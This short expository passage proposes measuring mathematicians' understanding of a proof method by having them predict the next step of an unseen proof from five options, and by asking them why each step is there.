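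Researchers could also measure surprise within a single proof, where it has more to do with understanding. They would give a mathematician the first half of a new proof and ask her which of five statements comes next. At first she might do no better than chance. After studying other proofs that use the same method, she should assign more probability to the right statement in a proof she hasn't seen. If months of study don't help good specialists, they probably haven't grasped the method. If they improve, they may have understood it or only learned what its steps tend to look like, so the researchers would still have to ask them why each step is there.
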